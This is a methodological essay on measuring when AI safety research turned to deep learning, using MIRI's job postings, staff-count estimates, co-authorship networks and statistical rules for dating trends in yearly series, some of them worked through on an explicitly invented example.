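MIRI, which produced much of agent foundations, is a good test case because several of its old advertisements are still online. MIRI (2014) sought mathematicians to work on Friendly AI theory. *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) advertised a job building theorem provers that can reason about programs like themselves. It came out on 18 March, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and did not mention machine learning. *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings*, from April 2017, instead sought interns to replicate recent machine learning papers and test alignment ideas in code. In its *2018 Update*, published that November, MIRI told applicants that they didn't need a machine learning background.

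| Date | Role | Mathematics and logic | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Mathematical researcher | Central | Not mentioned |
| March 2016 | Research fellow in type theory (a branch of logic used in programming) | Central | Not mentioned |
| April 2017 | Software engineering intern | Not requested | Most of the work, but experience only "a plus" |
| November 2018 | Researchers and engineers | Thinking in "math or code" | Background not needed |

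An analyst who coded these advertisements by subject would date MIRI's turn to machine learning to 2017. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI explained the turn by saying that AlphaGo and other developments had led its staff to expect human-level AI sooner and to think it more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems. The April 2017 advertisement came 15 months after AlphaGo's first win was publicly announced in January 2016.

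In August 2016, eight months before it advertised for engineers, MIRI had already announced that half its research team would work on a new agenda about machine learning systems (MIRI, 2016). Measured to that announcement, the lag after AlphaGo is only seven months.

More importantly, the change didn't last. In July 2017 MIRI (2017) reported that four researchers had joined, two had left and its priorities had shifted. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explains that the institute had cut back on the machine learning agenda, which had proved less tractable than its other work, and that the people working on it had moved on. MIRI was starting other projects that involved a lot of programming, but it wrote in the *2018 Update* that it was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks". *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, by an outside reviewer, similarly found that MIRI's move towards machine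 learning had been smaller in practice than it had seemed. MIRI's own account is more convincing, because the reviewer relied partly on published research and MIRI had been keeping more and more of its results private since early 2017.

The postings showed what MIRI hoped to do in April 2017, but not that it would keep doing it or that it had changed its mind about theory. A type theorist and a software engineer do different jobs, so we can learn little from comparing the two advertisements about what MIRI wanted from its theorists in 2017. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) was still very interested in hiring pure researchers. A fairer comparison would use advertisements for the same role at different dates. MIRI's four advertisements are also far too few to calculate a yearly share.

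### How well postings track hiring

Economists have mostly tested how well job postings track hiring across whole economies. *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2024) compared each occupation's share of postings on the job site Indeed with its share of new hires. The correlation was between 0.72 and 0.86 in Britain, Ireland, France, Germany and the Netherlands, but only 0.65 in Italy and 0.53 in Spain. In Italy and Spain, a few occupations, including software development, made up a large part of the postings.

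These figures are encouraging, but Indeed was checking its own data. The correlation could also be high mainly because large occupations are large in both sources, which wouldn't show that advertisements and hiring rise at the same time. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD paper, compared postings with official vacancies in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. The two matched considerably better by region than by industry or occupation, and an analyst of research skills needs the match by occupation.

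*The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) used a monthly survey of about 16,000 American workplaces and found that those with no vacancies at the end of one month made 42% of all hires in the next. The survey counted a job as vacant even if the employer was recruiting only by word of mouth, so this figure is not enough to support Work Shift's conclusion that hiring depends heavily on channels other than advertisements. At least part of the 42% came from jobs that employers opened and filled within the month. A monthly check of a careers page would miss many of those jobs.

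Hires per vacancy also varied widely, at 0.8 in the information industry and 3.1 in construction, and were more than twice as high at workplaces with under 50 staff as at those with over 1,000. Workplaces with stable staff numbers filled 1% to 2% of their vacancies each day, while those growing by 7% or more in a month filled over 10%. If AI safety organisations behave the same way, postings will understate hiring during a boom. However, researchers who linked online advertisements to Danish employment records from 2003 to 2009 found that hires per vacancy were about the same for fast-growing and slow-growing firms. In the same data, roughly 40% of hires were returning to a former employer and another 20% came through personal networks.

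None of these studies covers small research organisations, where personal contact probably matters more in hiring. In 2014 MIRI told would-be researchers to apply for a workshop rather than apply directly. In 2018 it was still recruiting through workshops, summer programmes and conversations with staff.

MIRI's record also shows that advertisements and plans can differ from actual hires. Its 2017 internship advertisement covered several batches of interns, and MIRI intended to try out many more people than it would keep. It hired one person from that summer's trials. In December 2017 the institute planned to add about ten research staff in two years, mostly engineers. It introduced two new engineers, one with a doctorate in mathematics and the other a former software architect, without mentioning machine learning for either. In November 2018 MIRI (2018) announced that it had recruited Edward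 Kmett, known for his work in Haskell, a programming language popular with logicians.

That month Shlegeris expected MIRI to hire about ten more engineers over the next year. He later said it had hired around five, though an outsider had counted only two because MIRI hadn't announced the others. Shlegeris called full-time offers "somewhat of a trailing indicator", since MIRI liked to get to know people first and increasingly used internships and trials. A data series based on hiring announcements would therefore have lagged and missed some hires.

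Some advertisements lead to no hire. Work Shift warns that employers sometimes advertise a job that doesn't exist in order to collect résumés, or when they have already chosen somebody. It reports no known analysis of how often advertisements lead to hires. MIRI's type theory advertisement stayed online until at least 2022, when the institute added a note that it wasn't actively seeking to fill the role. Counting every open advertisement each year would give a type theory vacancy in every year from 2016 until that note, while counting each advertisement only when it first appeared would give one vacancy, in 2016. AI has probably made job postings a less reliable measure in recent years, since economists have found that employers who receive AI-written drafts post more jobs, with less informative descriptions.

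### Demand and staff in post

Staff counts exclude unfilled jobs but respond more slowly than postings. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured companies' investment in AI from their employees' résumés. Babina (2025) plots AI's share of job postings alongside its share of workers' résumés from 2007 to 2018, on scales that go up to 0.8% for postings and 0.3% for résumés. Postings show what employers want now, whereas résumés include people hired in earlier years. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina warns more generally that datasets measuring different things can lead to different conclusions.

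A simple model shows how far apart the two dates can be. Suppose an organisation stays the same size and replaces a fraction $h$ of its staff each year, with leavers typical of the whole staff. If $q_t$ is the share of new hires who are machine learning engineers, their share of all staff, $w_t$, follows

$$w_{t+1} = (1-h)\,w_t + h\,q_t$$

Suppose an organisation replaces 20% of its staff each year, and machine learning engineers rise at once from none to half of its new hires. They make up 10% of staff after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three. Their share takes a little over three years to get halfway to its final level of 50%, even though the job advertisements changed immediately. A growing organisation gets there sooner. If existing staff retrain, the work can change without any new hires, so distinguishing new hires from existing staff matters here too.

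### The staff counts of 2022 and 2025

The best-known counts of AI safety staff come from one analyst, who published estimates in 2022 and 2025. The estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical (such as policy and governance) | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The analyst used web searches and an AI research tool to list 70 technical organisations for 2025, and made an "intuitive guess" of each one's size from its team page, LinkedIn and publications. Exponential curves fitted to the data gave yearly growth of 24% in the number of technical organisations and 21% in their staff.

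The rise in non-technical staff from 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025 is misleading. The analyst's own curve for that group shows growth of about 30% a year, which would put the 2022 figure at about 230. Better coverage in the later count probably explains much of the difference. Coverage of technical organisations also improved, as the 2022 list had 20 of them, while the 2025 list has 39 founded by 2022.

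Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. The 2025 list had Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical safety staff at about 18, not 10, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had over 40 people, not 30. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where the analyst had counted 25 staff, suggested that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

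The larger objection was that the list counts people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. It includes some university groups but misses many academics, especially those who don't describe their work as safety. Several readers also noticed missing organisations, including Chinese ones. The list largely omits researchers who divide their time between safety and other work, as well as company staff who make products safer without belonging to a safety team. The analyst agreed that this could leave out a lot of people. These gaps matter for dating the turn to deep learning, because the count would tend to miss machine learning researchers who take up safety part-time at a university or in a product team.

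### Reconstructing earlier years

Nobody counted the field's staff every year, so the analyst worked backwards from founding dates and current sizes. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from almost nobody at its founding to its current size. The 2025 model was simpler and gave each organisation its current size in every year since its founding. Applying both to the 2025 list of technical organisations shows how much this matters:

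| Year | Constant size since founding | Straight-line growth from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2021 | 264 | 104 |

Under the constant model, the field nearly doubles in 2016, just after AlphaGo. This happens only because five organisations and research groups on the list were founded that year, and the model counts all 52 of their present staff from the start. The field jumps again in 2021, when Anthropic enters with 40 people in its first year. Both jumps are much smaller under the straight-line model.

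A reader who remembered 2015 guessed that the field had at most 30 people then. The analyst agreed that the new estimate of about 50 was too high and pointed to DeepMind, which the constant model gives 30 safety staff in every year from its founding in 2010. The same model gives MIRI ten researchers from 2000 onwards, but in a 2015 advertisement for an office manager, MIRI described growing from one full-time researcher in 2013 to probably six by the end of 2015. The straight-line model gives about six and a half for 2015, which is close, but its figure of about six for 2013 is too high. In reply to the reader, the analyst suggested going back to straight-line growth from one person, but noted that this would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

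The choice of model also changes the growth rate. From 2015 to 2025, the same list gives about 27% annual growth with constant sizes and 37% with straight-line growth. The published rate for technical staff fell from 28% in the 2022 estimate to 21% in the 2025 estimate, and the switch of model could explain some or all of the drop. Another reader noticed that estimates for past years kept rising and inferred that the current count might be 50% to 100% too low. Missing organisations could well produce that pattern, but the new model would too, because it raises the figures for early years even if the list stays the same.

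The labels are a bigger problem than the totals for measuring the turn to deep learning, because each organisation has one category, based on what it does now. OpenAI and Truthful AI are both listed under "LLM safety" with founding dates of 2016, so the reconstruction counts 18 people as working on the safety of large language models two years before OpenAI released its first GPT model. MIRI stays under agent foundations even for the months when half its researchers were supposed to be working on machine learning. To detect a change of subject within an organisation, an analyst would need old team pages and a separate category for each person in each year.

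### Founding dates and new teams

Founding dates don't require guesses about size, and anyone can usually find them to within a few months. But they lag behind shifts in research focus, because people rarely start an organisation to work on a topic they have just discovered. The 2025 list puts Anthropic under interpretability with a founding date of 2021, but Distill had already been publishing interpretability research for several years. The affiliations on earlier papers can show where an organisation's founders worked before.

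Announcements of new teams can also come well after interest in a topic begins. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, and the team soon had about 20 people, but the company already had a smaller alignment team of perhaps five to ten. Dating OpenAI's interest in alignment from the announcement would be wrong by years, though July 2023 is a good date for its decision to expand the work. Founding dates and team announcements are therefore most useful for setting the latest date by which interest must have begun.

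## Co-authorship networks

The author lists on papers record who works with whom, so they can show changes in research focus that don't appear in staff lists. For example, if theorists who used to write alone or with each other start writing papers with people who train neural networks, they may be turning to deep learning, even if their job titles and employers stay the same. Analysts look for such changes in a co-authorship network, in which each author is a node and a link connects any two authors who have written a paper together.

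### From author lists to weighted links

A paper with $n$ authors creates $n(n-1)/2$ links, so five authors produce 10 links and fifty produce 1,225. Without a correction, a few papers from large company teams could make up most of the network. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, assumed that people on a long author list know one another less well, as if each of them divided their time equally among their co-authors. The link between authors $i$ and $j$ then has the weight

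$$w_{ij} = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{n_k - 1}$$

where the sum covers every paper $k$ that they wrote together and $n_k$ is its number of authors. Two people who shared three papers, with four, two and three authors, have a link of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6.

A 2026 network of AI safety papers, discussed below, uses $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ and calls this "Newman's weighting", but Newman proposed $1/(n-1)$. The difference is large for long author lists:

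| Weight per link | One link, 5 authors | One author's links, 5 authors | Whole paper, 5 authors | Whole paper, 50 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 4 | 10 | 1,225 |
| $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 175 |
| $1/(n-1)$ | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 25 |

With Newman's weight, an author's links from any joint paper add up to 1. With the square root, they add up to 2 on a five-author paper and 7 on a fifty-author paper. Both weights give more total weight to papers with more authors. The fifty-author paper has 10 times the total weight of the five-author paper with Newman's weight and 35 times with the square root. If author lists in machine learning get longer, the field's share of all link weight will rise even if its share of papers doesn't. Giving each link a weight of 1 divided by the paper's number of links avoids this, because every joint paper then has a total weight of 1.

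Theoretical papers tend to create fewer co-authorship links because they have fewer authors, and a paper with one author creates none. In Newman's data for 1995 to 1999, papers in theoretical high-energy physics had 1.99 authors on average, compared with 8.96 in a database that also covered experiments.

Ambiguous names can also cause errors in co-authorship networks. Newman found 45,685 authors in a physics archive when he identified people by surname and first initial, and 52,909 when he used all their initials. Treating two people with the same name as one person can create a link between groups that never worked together.

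### Overlapping windows

A network built from all years at once can't show when a change happened. *BASIC* (2025) describes the communities in a collaboration network covering 1981 to 2021 as a "retrospective, time-aggregated map". Adding each new year to the earlier ones doesn't solve the problem, because the largest connected group naturally grows as papers accumulate. *Who is Who in Phylogenetic Networks* (2016) points this out and instead compares periods of equal length, such as 2005–2009, 2006–2010 and 2007–2011.

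Staudt, Schumm and colleagues (2013), in *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks*, define such a series by the width of the window and the step between windows. They set both to one year, the finest resolution that their computer science database allowed. Alignment had too few papers in its early years for that, so an analyst would need wider windows, which blur the date. Suppose the share of links to machine learning researchers jumps from 10% to 50% at the start of 2018, with the same number of links every year:

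| Window | Share of links |
|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 10% |
| 2016–2018 | 23% |
| 2017–2019 | 37% |
| 2018–2020 | 50% |

The three-year windows make the sudden jump look like a gradual rise. Labelling each window by its last year puts the halfway point two years later than labelling it by its first year. Labelling it by its middle year gives the correct date here. Neighbouring windows also share two of their three years, so two high values in a row are weaker evidence than they appear.

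### What to track

The most useful measure for the turn to deep learning is probably the share of alignment researchers' links that go to people with earlier machine learning papers:

$$m_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in A_t}\sum_{j \in M_t,\, j \neq i} w_{ij,t}}{\sum_{i \in A_t}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij,t}}$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of people who had published on alignment before window $t$, $M_t$ is the set who had published on machine learning before it, and $w_{ij,t}$ is the weight of their link within the window. "Before" should mean a fixed period, such as the previous five years. Otherwise $M_t$ will grow because the database covers more years. The measure will miss a theorist who learns machine learning on their own, and it will count a machine learning researcher who helps with a proof. Somebody therefore also has to check what the joint papers are about.

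The date of the first joint paper between two groups is exact but can be very misleading. On 1 June 2016, MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) announced a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate. This was about four months after Google announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. An analyst who treated the paper as the first link between MIRI and a deep learning company might report a four-month lag after AlphaGo.

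The paper is a link to a deep learning company, but its content doesn't support reading it as a turn to deep learning. It defines what it means for people to interrupt a learning agent safely, then proves that some methods of learning from rewards already meet the definition and that others can easily be made to. It also covers idealised agents that no computer could run. MIRI presented it as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that don't resist correction, which its own theorists had already worked on.

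Authors with more than one affiliation pose another problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, lists three institutions on its title page: DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. A dataset that kept only each author's first affiliation would record a link between DeepMind and Oxford but none with MIRI.

The distance between two communities is the number of links on the shortest path from a member of one to a member of the other. It should fall as alignment and machine learning researchers start to work together. But it also falls when everyone writes more joint papers, so analysts need to compare it with distances inside each community.

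Software can also detect communities and track their mergers. *Scalable dynamic community detection on temporal graphs using graph neural networks* (2026) does this for computer science. It matches communities in consecutive years by the Jaccard index, which is the number of authors in both divided by the number in either, and finds an early merger of two groups. This index understates continuity in a growing field. A community that keeps all its members and doubles in size scores only 0.5, the same as one that replaces a third of its members. Dividing the number of shared authors by the size of the smaller community instead gives the growing community a score of 1.

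Co-authorship communities are only loosely tied to research topics. When Staudt and colleagues compared their communities with the sets of people who published at each conference, the average best match on that second measure was 0.23, against 0.04 for random groups. Geography also affects the communities, and *BASIC* found several dominated by scholars from Belgium or China. Two communities could therefore merge because a researcher changed universities.

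Co-authorship networks can also show when a field formed. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied nine fields, including string theory and nanotechnology, and looked for when scattered groups of co-authors joined into one giant component containing most authors. This happened at 171 authors in quantum computing and 6,285 in sustainability science. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, found the same transition in many fields.

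This method dates the formation of a field rather than a change of subject within an existing one. But carbon nanotube research went through its own transition within nanotechnology, so an analyst could look for one in the co-authorship network of alignment papers on deep learning. The resulting date would be late, because many separate groups must collaborate first. In the fields Bettencourt and Kaiser studied, the transition came when authors averaged about two to four co-authors. A single five-author paper gives each author four, so those thresholds may not apply to AI today.

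### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

The largest network study of this area examines how much AI safety researchers collaborate with AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with keywords and then a language model, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords it matched, and labelled authors by their papers. Their author network excluded people with only one paper, who made up 78% of authors.

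A reported 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation ignores links to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. If so, the 83.1% covers only collaborations among people who had already stuck to one side. That is still well above the roughly 50% expected if those people paired at random, so the divide is real, but "over 80% of collaborations" probably makes the field sound more divided than it is.

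The abstract also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides, but the detailed results are about authors. The 5% of authors with the most links lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so the concentration comes almost entirely from the shape of the network and would appear between almost any two groups in it. Newman found something similar in physics, where, on average, 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single collaborator.

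The distances are also less clear-cut than the headline. Five or fewer links connect 23.6% of safety pairs, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

Text analysis also points to a divide between safety and ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how far they engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. It also measured the similarity of the two fields' texts by year of publication, which comes closer to showing when a shift happened. Because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, the study added preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers. Roytburg and Miller used only conference papers, so their data probably cover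 ethics, which has two large conferences, more completely than safety.

Roytburg and Miller's network can't be used to date the turn to deep learning, because it starts in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, and pools all six years. They found 510 papers for 2020 and 1,871 for 2024, so the pooled network mostly describes the later years. The 2025 total of 1,275 is too low because two of the biggest conferences weren't yet in the databases. The labels also don't separate deep learning from earlier kinds of work, since a proof about idealised agents and an experiment on a language model can both count as safety. The data and code are public, so somebody could relabel the papers and split them by year, but data for the years before 2020 would have to come from elsewhere.

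### Two hundred hand-picked papers

The 2026 network mentioned earlier reaches further back, covering 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. A group of social science doctoral students chose the papers. They started from landmark papers, followed discussions on forums and social media, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. They aimed to capture what practitioners regard as the canon.

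Over 95% of the authors belong to one connected group. People with more than one affiliation make up under 10% of all authors, but over 60% of the quarter who most often lie on the shortest paths between others. Most of them changed sector in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but leading universities rank well above them in eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for institutions with strong links to other high-scoring institutions. The students concluded that the companies are surprisingly insular. They also found that institutions were hardly more likely to work with their own type than with other types.

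One reader thought 200 papers were far too few and pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had by itself contributed to about 185 papers. Adding papers from similar programmes might bring the total to 400 or 500. Such programmes borrow mentors from universities and companies, and fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation, so universities may get credit for work done elsewhere. Another reader objected that the selection reflects what a few curators treat as canonical. About 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the 200.

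The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check and planned to try one eventually. They had avoided keywords because they feared these would distort the results in such a fragmented field. They hadn't used citations because adjusting for a paper's age was hard and a citation can mean many things. They accepted that the centrality of universities might be an artefact, and said they would check how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or had other ties to fellowships.

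I find the fellowship objection the most serious for dating shifts. If programmes that credit universities expanded partway through the decade, a series would show research moving to universities when it had moved to fellowships. The corpus is also small. Two hundred papers over eleven years is about 18 a year, so a single fifty-author paper could account for most of a year's links. A canon chosen in 2026 also favours early papers that later proved important, much as late tagging does on LessWrong.

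A version that could date the turn would need papers from at least 2010 onwards, including preprints, selected by the same rules every year. It would also need a label on each paper for theory or trained models, and each author's affiliation and publication record as they stood at the time. The analyst could then calculate $m_t$ for overlapping windows and repeat the calculation with the machine learning labels shuffled among authors, to see how much of any rise is due to growth in the number of machine learning researchers available to work with.

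### Late links and missing ones

Even a well-built co-authorship network would show a shift in research focus late, because two people become linked only when their paper appears. They may have worked together for months or years by then, and a project that fails leaves no link. Dating links by the first preprint instead of the conference version removes part of the delay. The rest is hard to estimate without asking the researchers when they started.

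Staudt and colleagues followed computer scientists invited to week-long research seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, to see whether attending led to more joint papers. Those who attended already formed a closer group than those who declined, and neither group showed a lasting increase in joint papers afterwards. Even seminars that brought together people who had rarely collaborated had no visible effect. A workshop that introduced alignment theorists to machine learning researchers might therefore not show up in the co-authorship network, even if it changed what they thought about.

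Forum posts leave a bigger gap in the network. Nearly all have a single author, and the people who helped appear in the acknowledgements or comments, if at all. Since theoretical alignment work tends to appear on the forum, many theorists are missing from the network or have few links in it. Suppose a theorist writes ten posts alone in 2016 and a first joint paper with three machine learning engineers in 2019. The theorist is missing from the network until 2019, and from then on has links only to machine learning engineers. They look like a newcomer from that field, although the analyst wants to date changes of direction like theirs.

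Staudt and colleagues also built a network with both authors and publications as nodes, which keeps work by a single author. Adding forum posts to a network like this would preserve the theorist's earlier record, but it wouldn't show whom the theorist had been talking to. Comments could supply some of those links, but a comment may be a sharp disagreement between two people who would never write a paper together.

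## Turning yearly counts into a date and a lag

Posts, papers, grants, job postings and co-authorship links all give an analyst the same thing in the end, a share for each year. Turning those shares into a date takes a rule, and reasonable rules can disagree by years even when the data contain no errors. Suppose the share of alignment papers that use deep learning went like this (the figures are invented):

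| 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 9% | 15% | 22% | 30% | 38% |

### Rules for dating one series

The earliest date anyone could defend is the first mention, which is the first year with any paper on the topic:

$$T_{\text{first}} = \min\{t : n_t > 0\}$$

Here that is 2012 or earlier, because the series already starts above zero. The date depends on a single paper, so one false match can make it wrong. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes a case from medicine. Software that labels biomedical papers took "SOF" to mean sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug first described in 2010. In reproductive biology, SOF has meant a fluid for growing embryos since the 1970s, so the software labeled papers as being about the drug decades before it was first described. At the point where Gracia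 dated the topic's rise, 26 of the 34 papers with the label were false matches. Similar errors can occur in alignment, where researchers shorten "eliciting latent knowledge" to ELK, which is also the name of an animal. The remedy is to read the oldest matches before trusting them.

A threshold rule waits until the topic reaches some share $c$ and stays there:

$$T_c = \min\{t : s_u \ge c \text{ for every } u \ge t\}$$

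The condition on later years rules out a brief spike. A threshold of 5% gives a date of 2016, and 10% gives 2017. The data give no reason to prefer either threshold, so the analyst should choose one before looking at the series.

Another option is to take the year in which the share first reaches half its final level:

$$T_{1/2} = \min\{t : s_t \ge \tfrac{1}{2}s_{\text{end}}\}$$

Half of the final value of 38% is 19%, which the series passes in 2018. Using half the final value avoids an arbitrary percentage and works for both large and small topics, but it assumes that the rise is over. If the series is still rising, the "final" value is only the latest one collected.

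Change point methods choose the date that makes a simple model fit best. The simplest model has one constant level before year $\tau$ and another from $\tau$ onwards. For each possible $\tau$, the analyst adds up the squared distances between the shares and the average of their own period:

$$E(\tau) = \sum_{t<\tau}(s_t - \bar{s}_{\text{before}})^2 + \sum_{t\ge\tau}(s_t - \bar{s}_{\text{after}})^2$$

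The error is 328 for a break in 2017, 256 for 2018 and 379 for 2019, and larger for all the remaining years. The best single break is therefore 2018, with an average of 6% before it and 30% from then on. But the series never stays at either level. This method gives a date even for a perfectly steady rise, which has no turning point, and that date falls near the middle of whatever period the analyst chose.

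A break in slope suits a gradual rise better. The model is two straight lines that meet at $\tau$:

$$s_t \approx a + bt + c\max(0,\, t-\tau)$$

The share changes by $b$ points a year before the break and by $b + c$ points a year after it. With the break in 2015, the best fit has slopes of 0.1 and 6.8 points a year, and a squared error of 7.1. A break in 2016 fits almost as well, with an error of 8.6, but breaks in 2014 and 2017 fit much worse, with errors of 40 and 29.

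The lines can also meet between two yearly points, in which case the best position is 0.45 of a year after the 2015 point, with an error of only 2.1. A yearly share describes the whole year, so it belongs at the middle of the year on the time axis, which puts the bend in December 2015. An analyst who reported "2015" and measured lags from January would be off by almost a year.

### Burst detection

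*Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) gives a method for deciding when a topic switches from a normal state to a busy one. Kleinberg began with an overfull email archive, but the paper includes a version of the method for papers that arrive in batches, such as those at a yearly conference.

In the two-state version, the normal rate $p_0$ is the topic's share over the whole period, and the busy rate is $p_1 = kp_0$, where the analyst chooses $k$. If $n_t$ of the $N_t$ papers in a year are on the topic, the cost of placing that year in state $i$ is

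$$-\ln\left[\binom{N_t}{n_t}p_i^{\,n_t}(1-p_i)^{N_t-n_t}\right]$$

This value is low when the rate $p_i$ makes the observed count likely. Moving up to the busy state adds a penalty of $\gamma \ln m$, where $m$ is the number of batches and $\gamma$ is usually 1. Moving back down adds nothing. The program finds the sequence of states with the lowest total. The penalty stops it from declaring a burst every time a count jumps. Because returning to the busy state would add the penalty again, a burst can also continue through a conference at which the topic doesn't appear.

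Suppose the invented series has 100 papers a year. Then 126 of the 900 papers are on deep learning, so the normal rate is 14%, and with $k = 2$ the busy rate is 28%. The normal state fits 2017 better, by 4.7 in log-likelihood. The busy state fits the later years better, by 1.4 in 2018, 8.4 in 2019 and 15.3 in 2020. The total gain of 25 exceeds the penalty of 2.2 for switching to the busy state, so the burst starts in 2018. With $k = 3$ it starts in 2019.

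Kleinberg ran the method on every word in the titles of papers from two pairs of computer science conferences. Some of the bursts are ones researchers in the field would expect, such as "mining" from 1995 and "xml" from 1999 at the database conferences. Others reflect only spelling and fashion. "Base" bursts in the late 1970s because many authors still wrote "data base" as two words, and "how" bursts at the theory conferences between 1982 and 1988, when titles beginning "How to" were popular. So burst detection needs the same vocabulary checks as any other keyword count.

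The choice of software can also change the date. Binder's *kleinberg {bursts}* documents a program for streams of individually dated items, such as forum posts. The program starts each burst at the last event before the change of state, so that the burst includes the first unusually short gap between events. If posts on a topic were rare beforehand, that event could be weeks earlier than the post an analyst would otherwise have chosen.

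Gracia tested whether burst detection could pick topics that were about to grow in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. Of its 120 picks for 2017 to 2022, 45 at least tripled their yearly papers within three years and reached 100 papers, compared with about two expected by chance. Another 10 shrank by at least 30%, the number expected by chance. Gracia's company sells lists from a competing detector, so Gracia had little incentive to exaggerate how well burst detection works. The test is good evidence that bursts can pick out growing topics, but it doesn't show whether the bursts start on the right date.

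### Two more years of data

The dates from some of these rules move when new data arrive, even if the old data stay the same. Suppose the invented series continues to 45% in 2021 and 52% in 2022, still with 100 papers a year:

| Rule | Date using 2012–2020 | Date using 2012–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First mention | 2012 or earlier | 2012 or earlier |
| 5% threshold | 2016 | 2016 |
| 10% threshold | 2017 | 2017 |
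| Half of final level | 2018 | 2019 |
| Break in level | 2018 | 2019 |
| Break in slope (whole years) | 2015 | 2015 |
| Burst ($k = 2$) | 2018 | 2019 |

Three of the seven dates move a year later, although nothing about 2018 has changed. They move because half the final level is now 26%, the level model has higher shares to average, and the burst model has a higher normal rate. Two analysts who use the same rule at different times could easily mistake the difference in their dates for a disagreement about the history.

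The rules also date different stages of growth. A break in slope marks when the rise began, while the half-level and burst dates mark when the topic had become large. Measured in whole years from the ImageNet result of 2012, the lag is three years to the break in slope but six to the burst. For AlphaGo, whose first win became public in January 2016, the break in slope comes just before the announcement and the burst two years after it, so the choice of rule changes the order of events.

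### Putting an interval around the date

A rule gives a single date, but that date would probably have been different if a few papers had appeared a year earlier or later. One way to measure this uncertainty is to treat the observed shares as the true ones, use them to draw a new random count for each year, and apply the rule again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the dates form an interval.

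For the 5% threshold, the chances can be worked out without a simulation. With 100 papers a year, the rule gives:

| Date | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2014 or earlier | 6% |
| 2015 | 29% |
| 2016 | 60% |
| 2017 | 5% |

The 95% interval for the date runs from 2014 to 2017 because, with 100 papers a year, a true share of 4% often produces five or more papers. With 1,000 papers a year, the rule would give 2016 more than nine times in ten. The date would be much less reliable without the condition that the share stays above the threshold. With 100 papers a year, there would then be a 60% chance that at least one year before 2016 reaches 5% by luck.

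The break in slope is not much more precise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about a year either way, from late 2014 to early 2017. The AlphaGo announcement falls within that interval, so even this very smooth series can't show whether the rise began before or after the announcement.

Nine yearly points give wide intervals partly because the slope model estimates a starting level, two slopes and a date from them. Most of the information about the date also comes from the points on either side of the bend, so adding 2021 and 2022 would improve the estimate of the later slope but do little to date the bend more precisely. Monthly data avoid rounding the date to a year but otherwise add little precision, because splitting the same papers into twelve times as many points makes each point noisier, and the two effects roughly cancel.

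These intervals cover only random variation in the counts. They leave out errors in deciding which papers are on the topic, and they treat papers as independent even when one group publishes five on the same project. Redrawing whole research groups or authors instead of single papers gives a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

The lag between two series is the difference between two dates, so the uncertainty in both dates affects it. If each date has an error of a year either way and the errors are independent, the lag has an error of about 1.4 years. An apparent lag of one year between forum posts and papers would then be compatible with no lag.

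### Was there a break at all?

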